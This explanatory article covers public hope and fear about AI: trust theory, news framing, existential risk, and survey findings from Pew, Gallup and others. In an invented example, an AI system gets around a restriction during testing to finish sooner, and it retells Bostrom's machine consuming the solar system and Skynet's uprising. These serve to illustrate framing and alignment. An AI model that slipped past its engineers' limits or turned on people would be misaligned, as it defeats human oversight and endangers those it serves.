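# Public hope and fear about AI, and how media framing affects trust

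## What trust, framing and existential risk mean

In surveys, many people express both high hopes for artificial intelligence (AI) and fear of it. An office worker who uses a chatbot every day to draft letters and tidy up spreadsheets may hope that AI will help find cures for cancer and dementia, but also tell a pollster that it may threaten humanity's survival. Psychologists call this ambivalence, which means holding strong positive and strong negative views of the same thing at once. Researchers in psychology, communication studies and engineering have tried to work out where these mixed views come from, what news coverage contributes to them, and how they relate to people's willingness to trust AI.

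Her answers are weaker evidence about trust than they seem. Using the chatbot is a behaviour, while her hope for cures and her fear are guesses about what the technology could achieve and how badly it could go wrong. With the same hope and fear, she could trust the chatbot with her tax return or trust neither it nor the company that runs it. It helps to distinguish fear of AI (expecting harm from it) from distrust of AI (being unwilling to depend on the systems without supervision), and both from distrust of the people who make it.

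### Trust and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the other will do something important to the person trusting them, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The condition about monitoring is essential because a manager who reads every letter before the clerk posts it takes no risk and so doesn't need to trust the clerk.

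Earlier researchers had proposed anywhere from one to ten qualities that make someone worth trusting, and Mayer and colleagues reduced these to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so colleagues may trust an analyst with a calculation but not with a phone call to an important customer. Benevolence is goodwill towards the trusting person, beyond anything the trusted party gains from the relationship. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. A firm that consistently pursued profit at all costs would therefore lack integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejects that principle.

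Someone can have some of these qualities and lack others, as Mayer and colleagues illustrated with an employee looking for a mentor. A brilliant and honest manager who feels no attachment to him might use the mistakes he confesses in whatever way helps the company most. A kind manager who doesn't understand office politics might do real damage by mentioning them to the wrong person. Trustworthiness is therefore a matter of degree and varies by domain, so asking whether people trust someone is incomplete without specifying what they trust that person to do.

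In the rest of the model, people differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most when they know nothing yet about the other party. They weigh their trust against the risk they perceive in the situation, and act if the trust is greater. This risk covers the stakes and the odds apart from anything to do with the particular trustee, so the office worker may trust her chatbot equally on two evenings but ask it for a recipe on one and decline to ask about a drug dose on the other. The outcome then informs her next judgement. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to count most early on, when people have only reputation to go by, and benevolence to count more later, as dealings reveal it. Motives are much harder to check with an AI system or a distant company.

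This account of trust has to be stretched to cover AI. Mayer and colleagues wrote about two specific people in an organisation, and they limited trust to a party that seems to act with a will of its own. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but he does not trust the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes a related test that goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier. We can feel betrayed when trust fails, but only disappointed when something we merely relied on, such as an alarm clock, fails. It is not obvious whether a chatbot can be trusted in this sense or only relied on. Part of the answer may be that people who say they distrust AI sometimes mean the company behind it, which certainly can betray them.

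### Reliance, and trust in machines

Engineers took a more permissive view. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of how people work with automated equipment, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguished this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour. An intention to rely comes between the two, and trust does not always lead to reliance.

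Their examples show that these concepts can occur without one another. An operator may trust an automated system and intend to use it, but not rely on it because he is too busy to switch it on. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted and relied on its automated navigation system, and neither the trust nor the reliance was justified. The system malfunctioned, nobody intervened, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite error and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Those controllers were somewhat trustworthy, at least in ability, but the operators did not trust them. Reliance without trust is just as common. An employee whose firm requires him to use a chatbot, and who checks every line it produces, relies on it without trusting it.

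Lee and See used "calibration" to mean the match between trust and what a system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. They added that trust can be too coarse, as when a person trusts a reliable system and an unreliable one almost equally, or trusts every function of a system equally when only some deserve it. On this account, more trust is not better in itself, and a campaign that raised public trust in AI across the board would worsen calibration wherever the systems were bad.

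Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed 127 studies from 101 papers, all experiments in which people used an automated system to reach a goal, and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's overall tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or setting. Situational trust depends on the context of a particular interaction. Learned trust is the user's evaluation of the system, based on past experience or the current interaction. An office worker, for example, may generally trust machines (dispositional), be warier of a chatbot when a mistake would cost her money (situational), and stop asking it for references after it invents one (learned).

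The studies Hoff and Bashir reviewed ended in June 2013, long before conversational AI was in general use, and their participants all had a system in front of them. But much public opinion about AI concerns systems that respondents have never used. Cheung and Ho (2026), in *Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence*, asked people in Singapore about a technology that few of them can have encountered, and measured the propensity to trust AI as a general trait. With so little experience, respondents probably rely on their disposition and on what they have heard, much of it from the news.

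### Framing and agenda setting

In *Framing*, Entman (1993) described framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them prominent in a text to promote a particular reading. A full frame includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, though many frames include only some of these. His example was the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented certain civil wars as problems, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy.

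An invented story about AI illustrates the same process. Suppose a company announces that its newest system has found a promising drug for a rare disease, and that during testing the system got around a restriction to finish sooner. Two reporters cover the announcement.

| Function of the frame | Medical progress | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Patients die waiting for treatments | A capable system slips past its engineers' limits |
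| Cause | Drug research is slow and labour is scarce | Companies build systems they do not understand |
| Moral judgement | Delay costs lives | Haste is reckless |
| Remedy | More funding and faster trials | Independent testing before release |

Both reporters can quote the company accurately, even if one opens with the drug and gets to the restriction in the eleventh paragraph while the other reverses the order. Entman argued that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes, because readers seldom supply the missing interpretation themselves. He also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. Readers bring their own mental frameworks, and a committed civil libertarian may reject compulsory AIDS testing even when a pollster presents it purely as a public health measure.

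The best-known demonstration of framing, which Entman retold, comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Seventy-two percent chose the first. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same programmes by how many people would die, so that the first meant 400 certain deaths, only 22 percent chose it.

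Those versions differed only in their description. News stories rarely differ in description alone, and Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, objected to researchers who call any difference in content a frame. An article about a technology's financial risks and one about its social consequences give readers different information. If the medical reporter had left out the broken restriction altogether, the two stories would, by this stricter standard, differ in their facts as well as their framing. The objection is fair, and it matters for experiments. If a frightening article about AI also contains new facts, readers may change their opinions because they learned those facts, not because of the framing.

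Agenda setting is the effect of news on which issues people consider important. It works through the amount of coverage and its placement. How important an issue seems relative to others is usually called its salience. McCombs and Shaw (1972) named the idea and first tested it in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also coded the political content of the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town. The media's emphasis on the main issues and the importance voters gave them correlated at 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

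That figure is startling, but it comes from comparing voters as a group with the media as a group over a short list of issues. McCombs and Shaw themselves said that it did not prove the effect. Editors might have been following their readers' concerns, or both might have been responding to the same events, especially the Vietnam War.

Scheufele and Tewksbury distinguish agenda setting, which concerns whether we think about an issue, from framing, which concerns how we think about it. Agenda setting makes an issue easier to call to mind. Framing suggests that one idea applies to another, as when a story about taxes encourages readers to judge them by their effect on unemployment. Maxwell McCombs later argued that framing is only a more detailed kind of agenda setting, though the dispute is partly about words. The distinction is still useful for AI, because a month of heavy coverage could push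 AI up the list of public worries without making anyone trust it less, while a single article comparing AI with nuclear weapons could change how a reader thinks about it even if it stays near the bottom of her list of worries.

### Existential risk, immediate harms and alignment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002). It is a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes extinction and a future in which people live on but can never recover what they have lost. A world war would not count if humanity eventually recovered, however terrible the war was. The disaster does not have to be likely. Bostrom counted the first atomic bomb test because some people at the time worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which physicists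 now know was impossible.

Few people outside the field use "existential risk" in this sense. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), a research centre at Oxford, noted that the term is jargon and that "extinction risk" is sometimes better because everyone understands it. A poll question about whether AI threatens human survival covers extinction but leaves out other existential risks.

Immediate harms are damage AI does now or soon, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. CADE's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, lists scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images among the malicious uses. Harms like these have victims and records. Other risks in the safety report remain uncertain but could be severe, and the case for them rests more on argument and forecast. People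 can worry about both immediate harms and these less certain risks.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its makers or users intend. In an early example of how it could fail, Bostrom imagined people telling a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The fault in this example is in the goal, but a system may also fail to do what its designers specified. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates research on defining a system's purpose from research on verifying that it works as specified. A system aligned with a company's wishes would not necessarily be trustworthy to the public, since the company might not want what is good for the public.

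### What surveys can show

Evidence about hope, fear and trust comes largely from surveys, and their designs support different conclusions. In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers the population. If enough of those selected take part, researchers can generalise the answers to that population and calculate the likely error. McCombs and Shaw drew their respondents at random from voter lists but kept only the undecided, so their results describe undecided voters in one town. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered to answer surveys, often for a small payment. Researchers commonly set quotas to make the group resemble the census, as Cheung and Ho did by age, gender and ethnicity for their 1,002 online respondents, but quotas cannot guarantee that people who join online surveys feel about technology as the rest of the population does. Surveying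 either kind of sample once cannot establish causes. If people who follow the news closely also favour drones, the news may have persuaded them, or they may follow it because they like technology. A survey experiment addresses this by giving randomly chosen groups different texts, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the texts. The effect may not last a week or persist after people read a rival story, though, and an experiment on volunteers is a less certain guide to its size in the whole population.

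## How hope and fear appear together in surveys

Expected benefit and expected risk are separate judgements, and the same person can rate both high. Pollsters often ask people to rate AI on a single scale from good to bad. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and also to cause a catastrophe has no obvious place on that scale. If she picks the middle, she gets the same score as people who expect very little from AI either way.

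In the invented example below, three residents of each of two towns give separate 0-to-10 ratings for the benefit and the risk they expect from AI. A single good-to-bad scale captures roughly the difference between the two ratings. The lower rating is a simple measure of ambivalence because it is high only when both ratings are high.

| Town | Resident | Benefit | Risk | Benefit minus risk | Lower rating |
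|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Both towns average zero on the single scale. Town A's residents hardly care, while Town B's residents have strong reasons on both sides, and their answers might depend on which reasons come to mind first.

In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 American adults on an online panel to rate separately how risky and how beneficial AI would be for society, each on a five-point scale (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). About 86 percent thought it would be at least somewhat risky, and 75 percent thought it would be at least somewhat beneficial. Those shares add up to 161 percent, so at least 61 percent of respondents must have given both answers.

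That count is generous because it includes people who chose "somewhat", which was the midpoint of each scale and an easy choice for someone with no firm view. On the top two points of the scales, the shares were 49 percent for risk and 26 percent for benefit. The overlap between these two groups could be anywhere from zero to about a quarter of respondents. Mixed views are therefore very common in this sample, but at most a minority were ambivalent in the strict sense of holding strong views on both sides. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, similarly found that almost as many people were nervous about AI as were excited, and that many were both.

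### Five American surveys

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, the economist Max Roser (2026) compared five surveys from 2026 that asked the general question in different ways. He accepted only probability samples. Quinnipiac University called randomly generated phone numbers, while Pew Research Center, Gallup, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos used online panels whose members had joined by random invitation. Roser excluded opt-in polls, citing one in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its random panel the same question, 3 percent did.

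| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | What respondents judged | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Whether AI's increased use in daily life makes them more concerned, more excited or equally both | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% equally both |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | AI overall, with a middle answer | 9% positive |
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% harm, 34% good |
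| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | AI's impact on the United States over ten years | 39% negative, 18% positive, 35% equal |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and the Washington Post | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good |

Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, but by very different margins. Pew found nearly six people who were mainly concerned for every one who was mainly excited. Annenberg found about two negative answers for every positive one, and Quinnipiac found fewer than two.

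The middle answer probably accounts for much of this. When a pollster offers one, someone who leans slightly one way can choose it, leaving only people with firmer views at the two ends. If they have to choose between harm and good, their slight lean counts as much as another person's firm conviction. The positive share was 9 percent in Pew's survey and 34 percent in Quinnipiac's, while the negative share hardly differed (52 and 55 percent). But Pew asked about a feeling and Quinnipiac about a forecast. Someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel mostly concerned about the harm, so these figures don't establish that most people in Pew's middle group lean towards hope. To isolate the effect of the middle answer, a pollster would have to ask the same question with and without it, in randomly chosen halves of one sample.

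Pew's middle group is also hard to interpret. "Equally concerned and excited" fits the residents of both invented towns. Pew did not offer "not sure" on this question and only 1 percent left it blank, so people without an opinion probably chose the middle too.

A second Pew question shows how much the wording matters. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) reports a February survey that asked respondents to forecast AI's effect on society over the next 20 years. Forty percent expected a negative effect, 16 percent a positive one and 31 percent an equal mix, and 13 percent were unsure. Those figures are much closer to Annenberg's, which cover a different period, than to Pew's own June figures. A change in opinion between February and June probably doesn't explain the gap, because the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence*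 (2026) found no significant change in the share expecting a negative impact between its February–March and June–July waves. The results seem to depend more on whether the question asks for a forecast or a feeling than on which organization runs the poll.

Most of the Annenberg respondents took part in both waves, and their forecasts of AI's impact on the country correlated at 0.64 between the two. People do not seem to be answering at random, though many changed their answers within four months.

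Respondents in Pew's February survey were less gloomy about their own lives than about society. Thirty-one percent expected AI to affect them negatively and 23 percent positively. Eom and colleagues found that the gap was almost entirely in how people rated risk. Forty-nine percent placed the risk to society in the top two categories, but 24 percent did so for themselves. For benefits, the figures were 26 percent for society and 25 percent for themselves. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, discussed a similar pattern in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, whose summary describes a "dual sentiment" in which people are willing to use AI for daily chores but have persistent worries about society. One possible reason is that people can check a forecast about themselves against their own use of a chatbot, but they learn about society largely from other people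 and the news. However, people also rate their own risk below everyone else's for many other hazards, so the gap may have little to do with AI.

### American opinion since 2021

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results of six surveys in which the center asked people whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
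|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

In 2021 Pew introduced the question with a short definition of AI, which mentioned recognising speech and pictures, and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". It later dropped both. The answers were nearly the same before and after the change, which suggests that the new wording did not spoil the comparison. The large shift came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the wording stayed the same. The concerned group grew by 14 points, and the excited and middle groups shrank.

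OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Ipsos also found a sudden shift in its international survey between 2022 and 2023, with little change since. People may have tried the chatbot and found it unsettling, read about it, or heard experts' warnings in the months that followed. National percentages can't separate these explanations, but they do show that overall concern in the United States barely moved over the next three years, even though AI systems became far more capable. Concern did change in some groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that it has continued to climb among young adults.

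### What people hope for

General questions about AI hide how much people's hopes depend on how it is used, because someone who is thrilled about AI in medical research and appalled by its effect on privacy still has to give one answer. Annenberg asked respondents to judge AI's impact on 13 areas over ten years. Medical research was the only area where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57 percent to 16. Government services came closest to an even balance, with 24 percent positive and 31 percent negative. For jobs, the figures were 12 and 58 percent, and for privacy and data security they were 6 and 69 percent. The order of the areas is only approximate, because the centre asked about seven in its first wave and six in its second, but the gap between medical research and privacy is very large.

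Frequent AI users were more hopeful than non-users about medical research, but about equally pessimistic about privacy. Among people who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, 72 percent expected it to benefit medical research, compared with 31 percent of those who had not used it. On privacy, 69 percent of frequent users and 68 percent of non-users expected harm. This suggests that more use does not simply go with a better opinion of AI. The survey cannot establish whether using AI raises people's hopes for medicine or whether hopeful people use it more.

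The AI company Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 through the polling firm YouGov. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*, 48 percent named curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's among their three biggest hopes for AI, 36 percent named help for people with disabilities, and 23 percent each named technological progress and an easier daily life. Sixty-four percent worried about job losses. YouGov's panel is opt-in, and even a very large sample does not remove the bias this can introduce. The question about hopes shows which ones people put first, but someone with only faint hopes may name three as readily as an enthusiast.

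Roser's title is accurate for the general questions he compared, but more specific questions can reverse the balance. When Eom and colleagues asked about using AI in science and technology, 45 percent agreed that it would improve the average person's life and 35 percent that it would worsen it. In the same list of statements, 70 percent agreed that it would have harmful unintended outcomes and 52 percent that it would have valuable ones. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which would inflate both figures. Even so, many respondents apparently expect AI in science both to improve life and to cause harm.

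People's hopes probably also depend on what they think AI will be able to do. Suppose two people agree about what AI can do today, but only one expects it to make major scientific discoveries within a few years. Her forecast is about capability and isn't necessarily hopeful. It gives her more reason to hope for new medicines, and perhaps more reason to worry about what else such a capable system could do, while the other person can dismiss both possibilities.

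In surveys from 2024, Pew Research Center (2025) found that AI experts were far more positive than the public about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs. Yet both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that government oversight would be too lax.

### What a fear of extinction means

When Quinnipiac asked Americans in September 2026 how concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned. Roser reasonably took this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but they may still think the risk is very small. The question asked only about what "could potentially" happen, and a parent may be very concerned about a one-in-a-thousand danger to her child. Concern is different from how likely people think extinction is and from what they would give up to prevent it.

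Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, measured the last two directly. They asked about extinction from any cause, including AI, nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. Participants came from opt-in online panels, and some samples were small, so the figures are a poor guide to opinion in whole countries.

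In the first American study, 185 people estimated the chance of human extinction within 100 years. The median estimate was 5 percent, but some very high answers raised the mean to 20 percent. The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 30 percent, and 71 percent of participants gave a threshold above their own estimate of the risk.

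A common way to weigh an unlikely disaster is to multiply its probability by the harm it would do, which gives an expected value. With about eight billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of extinction amounts to an expected 400 million deaths, not counting future generations. Coleman and colleagues noted that many experts would therefore make prevention the top priority at much lower odds. Most of their participants did not reason this way, or at least did not reach the same conclusion.

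People gave reducing the risk of extinction a much higher priority when asked about it alone than when asked to rank it against other issues. In the first study, 63 percent agreed that it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When 251 people in a later study ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

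The researchers then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half of the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered their median threshold for making extinction the top priority from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but made no detectable difference to how they would divide limited resources between extinction risks and other problems. In another experiment, some participants took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value. The lesson did not change their priorities, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent among those who did not take it.

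Coleman and colleagues' two experiments give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. Participants in the first leaned slightly towards preventing extinction over the other issues, whereas those in the second leaned slightly the other way, whether or not they had received the treatment. The order and content of the earlier questions may have affected their answers. The estimates of likelihood are not firm forecasts, since they can more than halve after a short lesson.

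In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied what people find bad about extinction. They used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone can agree that each outcome is worse than the one before, so the revealing question is which difference is greater. If deaths are what matters, the difference between the first two outcomes is much greater. If extinction is terrible mainly because humanity loses its whole future, the difference between the last two is greater, because survivors could rebuild.

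Among British participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23 percent thought the second step was worse. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers added a short text about the long future that survivors could have, and to 77 percent when they described that future as extremely good. American participants showed the same pattern at lower levels (19, 39 and 67 percent). Most people apparently think first of the people who would die, whereas Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. People who tell a pollster they fear AI could end humanity may therefore be afraid of a huge number of deaths, and a catastrophe that left some survivors might frighten them nearly as much.

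### Why concern differs between countries

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries. In the median country, 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited, 42 percent were equally both and 16 percent were more excited. About half were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) gives much lower shares for South Korea (16 percent) and India (19 percent). Even where few people were mainly concerned, "more excited" was not the most common answer in any country.

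Pew and Gallup each surveyed 37 countries in 2026, and their headline results point in opposite directions. *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (АПН, 2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the Pew survey, reports that concerned people outnumbered excited ones in most of the countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more people with positive than negative feelings in 34 of its 37 countries. The two surveys asked different questions and may have covered different countries. Pew asked how people felt about the increasing use of AI in daily life, and a person with generally positive feelings about AI may still be concerned about how quickly it is spreading. Some of Gallup's results also describe only adults who were aware of AI.

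National wealth may explain some of the differences between countries, but not all of them. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes high levels of worry in the West, although Gallup's results are generally optimistic. Yet in South Korea and Israel, which are both rich, excited people outnumbered concerned ones in 2026. Brazil is much poorer than the United States, but the same share of people, 52 percent, were mainly concerned in both countries.

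People in rich countries may worry more about AI because it threatens more of their jobs, an explanation that fits Nigeria but not South Korea. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, on an international poll by the research firm Public First, links pessimism in advanced economies to fears for office and entry-level work. In Pew's 2026 survey, Nigeria was the only country where slightly more people expected AI to create jobs than to destroy them, and one of the few where excited people outnumbered concerned ones. In South Korea, 76 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, the same share as in Australia, where 53 percent were mainly concerned. More than half of South Koreans also expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor. Yet they were no more concerned than excited, probably because they also expect large benefits.

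Within many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more often excited about it. In South Korea in 2025, 39 percent of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19 percent of those who had heard a little. In Greece, 52 percent of people who went online less often were mainly concerned, compared with 20 percent of those who were online almost constantly. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes the opposite pattern between countries in Gallup's results. People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West." Both patterns can hold at once. The keenest people in each country may adopt AI first, while something else about rich countries makes users and non-users alike more worried. Comparing national averages therefore cannot show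 how using AI more would change a person's feelings.

Age might explain part of the difference between countries, since older people were more concerned in most of the countries Pew surveyed in 2025. In Greece, 59 percent of older people were concerned, against 18 percent of younger people. Countries with young populations, such as Ghana and Nigeria, would then show less concern on average even if people of the same age felt the same everywhere. But South Korea has an old population and little concern. The age pattern may also be weakening, because younger people accounted for the recent growth in concern in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. The pattern was reversed in Annenberg's American survey, where 47 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, against 30 percent of those over 65.

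The share of people who say they are concerned may look low in some countries because many people do not answer. In several countries in 2025, people who were older, less educated or online less were less likely to answer Pew's question, but more likely to be concerned when they did. Nonresponse may also explain the results in Bangladesh, where excited people outnumbered concerned ones in 2026. Only 10 percent were mainly excited, so the great majority must have chosen the middle option or given no answer.

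Writers also attribute national differences to culture. Coleman and colleagues expected Chinese participants to give lower estimates of the chance of extinction than Americans, because people in more collectivist societies may worry less about technology and feel more optimistic about the future. The median Chinese estimate was higher, at 15 percent compared with 5 percent for Americans, but the difference was not statistically significant and only 143 Chinese participants remained after the attention check. Ipsos found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America, but a region is too broad a category to test a cultural explanation. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) studied 2024 data from 29 countries and found that people in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable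 with driverless cars and robotic surgery, while people in the Philippines, also in Asia, were the most concerned about both and about job losses.

Bautista and colleagues also estimated that only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in attitudes was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. National differences can still be visible. If country accounts for 6 percent of the variance, a typical country's average lies about a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread among individuals) from the overall average. But a person's nationality is a poor predictor of her view of AI, and her view of one use may not predict much about her view of another. Across the 29 countries, roughly six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs and 57 percent were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, while about half were uncomfortable with an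 operation by a robot.

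## Where the stories of salvation and destruction come from

Many of the hopes and fears that people report in surveys are far older than computers. In the *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BC, the disabled god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens who can understand and speak to help him at his forge. In another Greek legend, he makes Talos, a bronze giant who patrols the shores of Crete and throws boulders at invaders. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) reads these early machines as simple hopes for a servant who always obeys and a soldier who never tires. Darker stories spread in medieval Europe, where the scholar Roger Bacon was rumoured to have made a bronze head that could answer any question. Such tales end with the head being destroyed, sometimes by a person who mistrusts it. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots rebel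 and destroy their makers.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI, think these hopes and fears have a common source: people want machines that can do everything they can do and more. Such machines would need intellect and agency, and Dihal argued in a lecture at Cambridge that the qualities a machine would need to fulfil our hopes also give it the autonomy not to. This argument fits the robots of *R.U.R.* better than it fits a program that searches for new drugs, which needs no will of its own. A machine can also be dangerous while obeying. In Bostrom's example, the machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device is doing what people told it to do.

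### Four hopes and their matching fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted their themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear. In the first pair, immortality and inhumanity, people hope that AI will let them live much longer, perhaps forever, but fear losing their identity in the process. For example, a patient might have machines replace her failing heart, then her eyes, and later parts of her memory. Each operation makes sense to someone who wants to go on living, but after enough of them she may wonder whether she is still the same person. A legend about the philosopher René Descartes has a similar theme. After his five-year-old daughter died, he supposedly had a clockwork copy of her made and took it to sea, where horrified sailors threw it overboard.

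The hope for ease, a life free of work, goes with the fear of obsolescence, or becoming redundant. A chatbot that takes over the dull half of an office worker's job makes her day more pleasant, but she may lose her salary if it takes over the other half. Depending on machines can do harm even when nobody loses income. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, people rely on a machine for everything and worship it, until it fails.

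The third hope is gratification, meaning that AI could satisfy people's desires, including the desire for company. The matching fear is alienation, in which people no longer need one another. This could happen even when the AI works as intended, because an artificial friend who is always available and never in a bad mood could make human friends seem like hard work. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman* (1816), Nathanael falls in love with Olimpia, discovers that she is an automaton and kills himself.

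Dominance is the hope that AI will give people power over others, for instance through better weapons. The corresponding fear is an uprising, because a weapon clever enough to outwit the enemy may also outwit its owner. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) applied Cave and Dihal's scheme to popular films, including *The Terminator*. In that film, a military system called Skynet becomes self-aware, sees humans as a threat and goes to war with them.

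Cave and Dihal argued that control connects each hope with its fear. Experts at the workshops behind the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) reached a similar view, and an analysis of film subtitles presented there identified control, or its loss, as a recurring theme in films about AI. But "control" means different things in different pairs of hopes and fears. In an uprising, people lose control of the machine. A machine that perfectly obeys an employer can still make a worker obsolete, and her complaint is then against its owners. In alienation, the user could switch off the artificial friend at any time but doesn't want to.

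### A British survey of the eight stories

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) examined how well the British public knew these stories and how people felt about them. The 1,078 respondents came from an online panel that the market research firm GfK managed for the BBC, and their answers were weighted to match the makeup of the population. The 85 percent who had heard of AI read short versions of all eight stories in random order, without being told which were hopes and which were fears. They rated their feelings about each story from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), with scores of 1 to 3 counted as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement. They also rated how likely each story was to come true, on a similar scale.

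| Story | Shortened wording | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | AI medicine might let us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | AI might make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | Computers might do more tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | Machines might replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
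| Gratification | AI might become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | We might prefer AI to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | AI might strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Computers might become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

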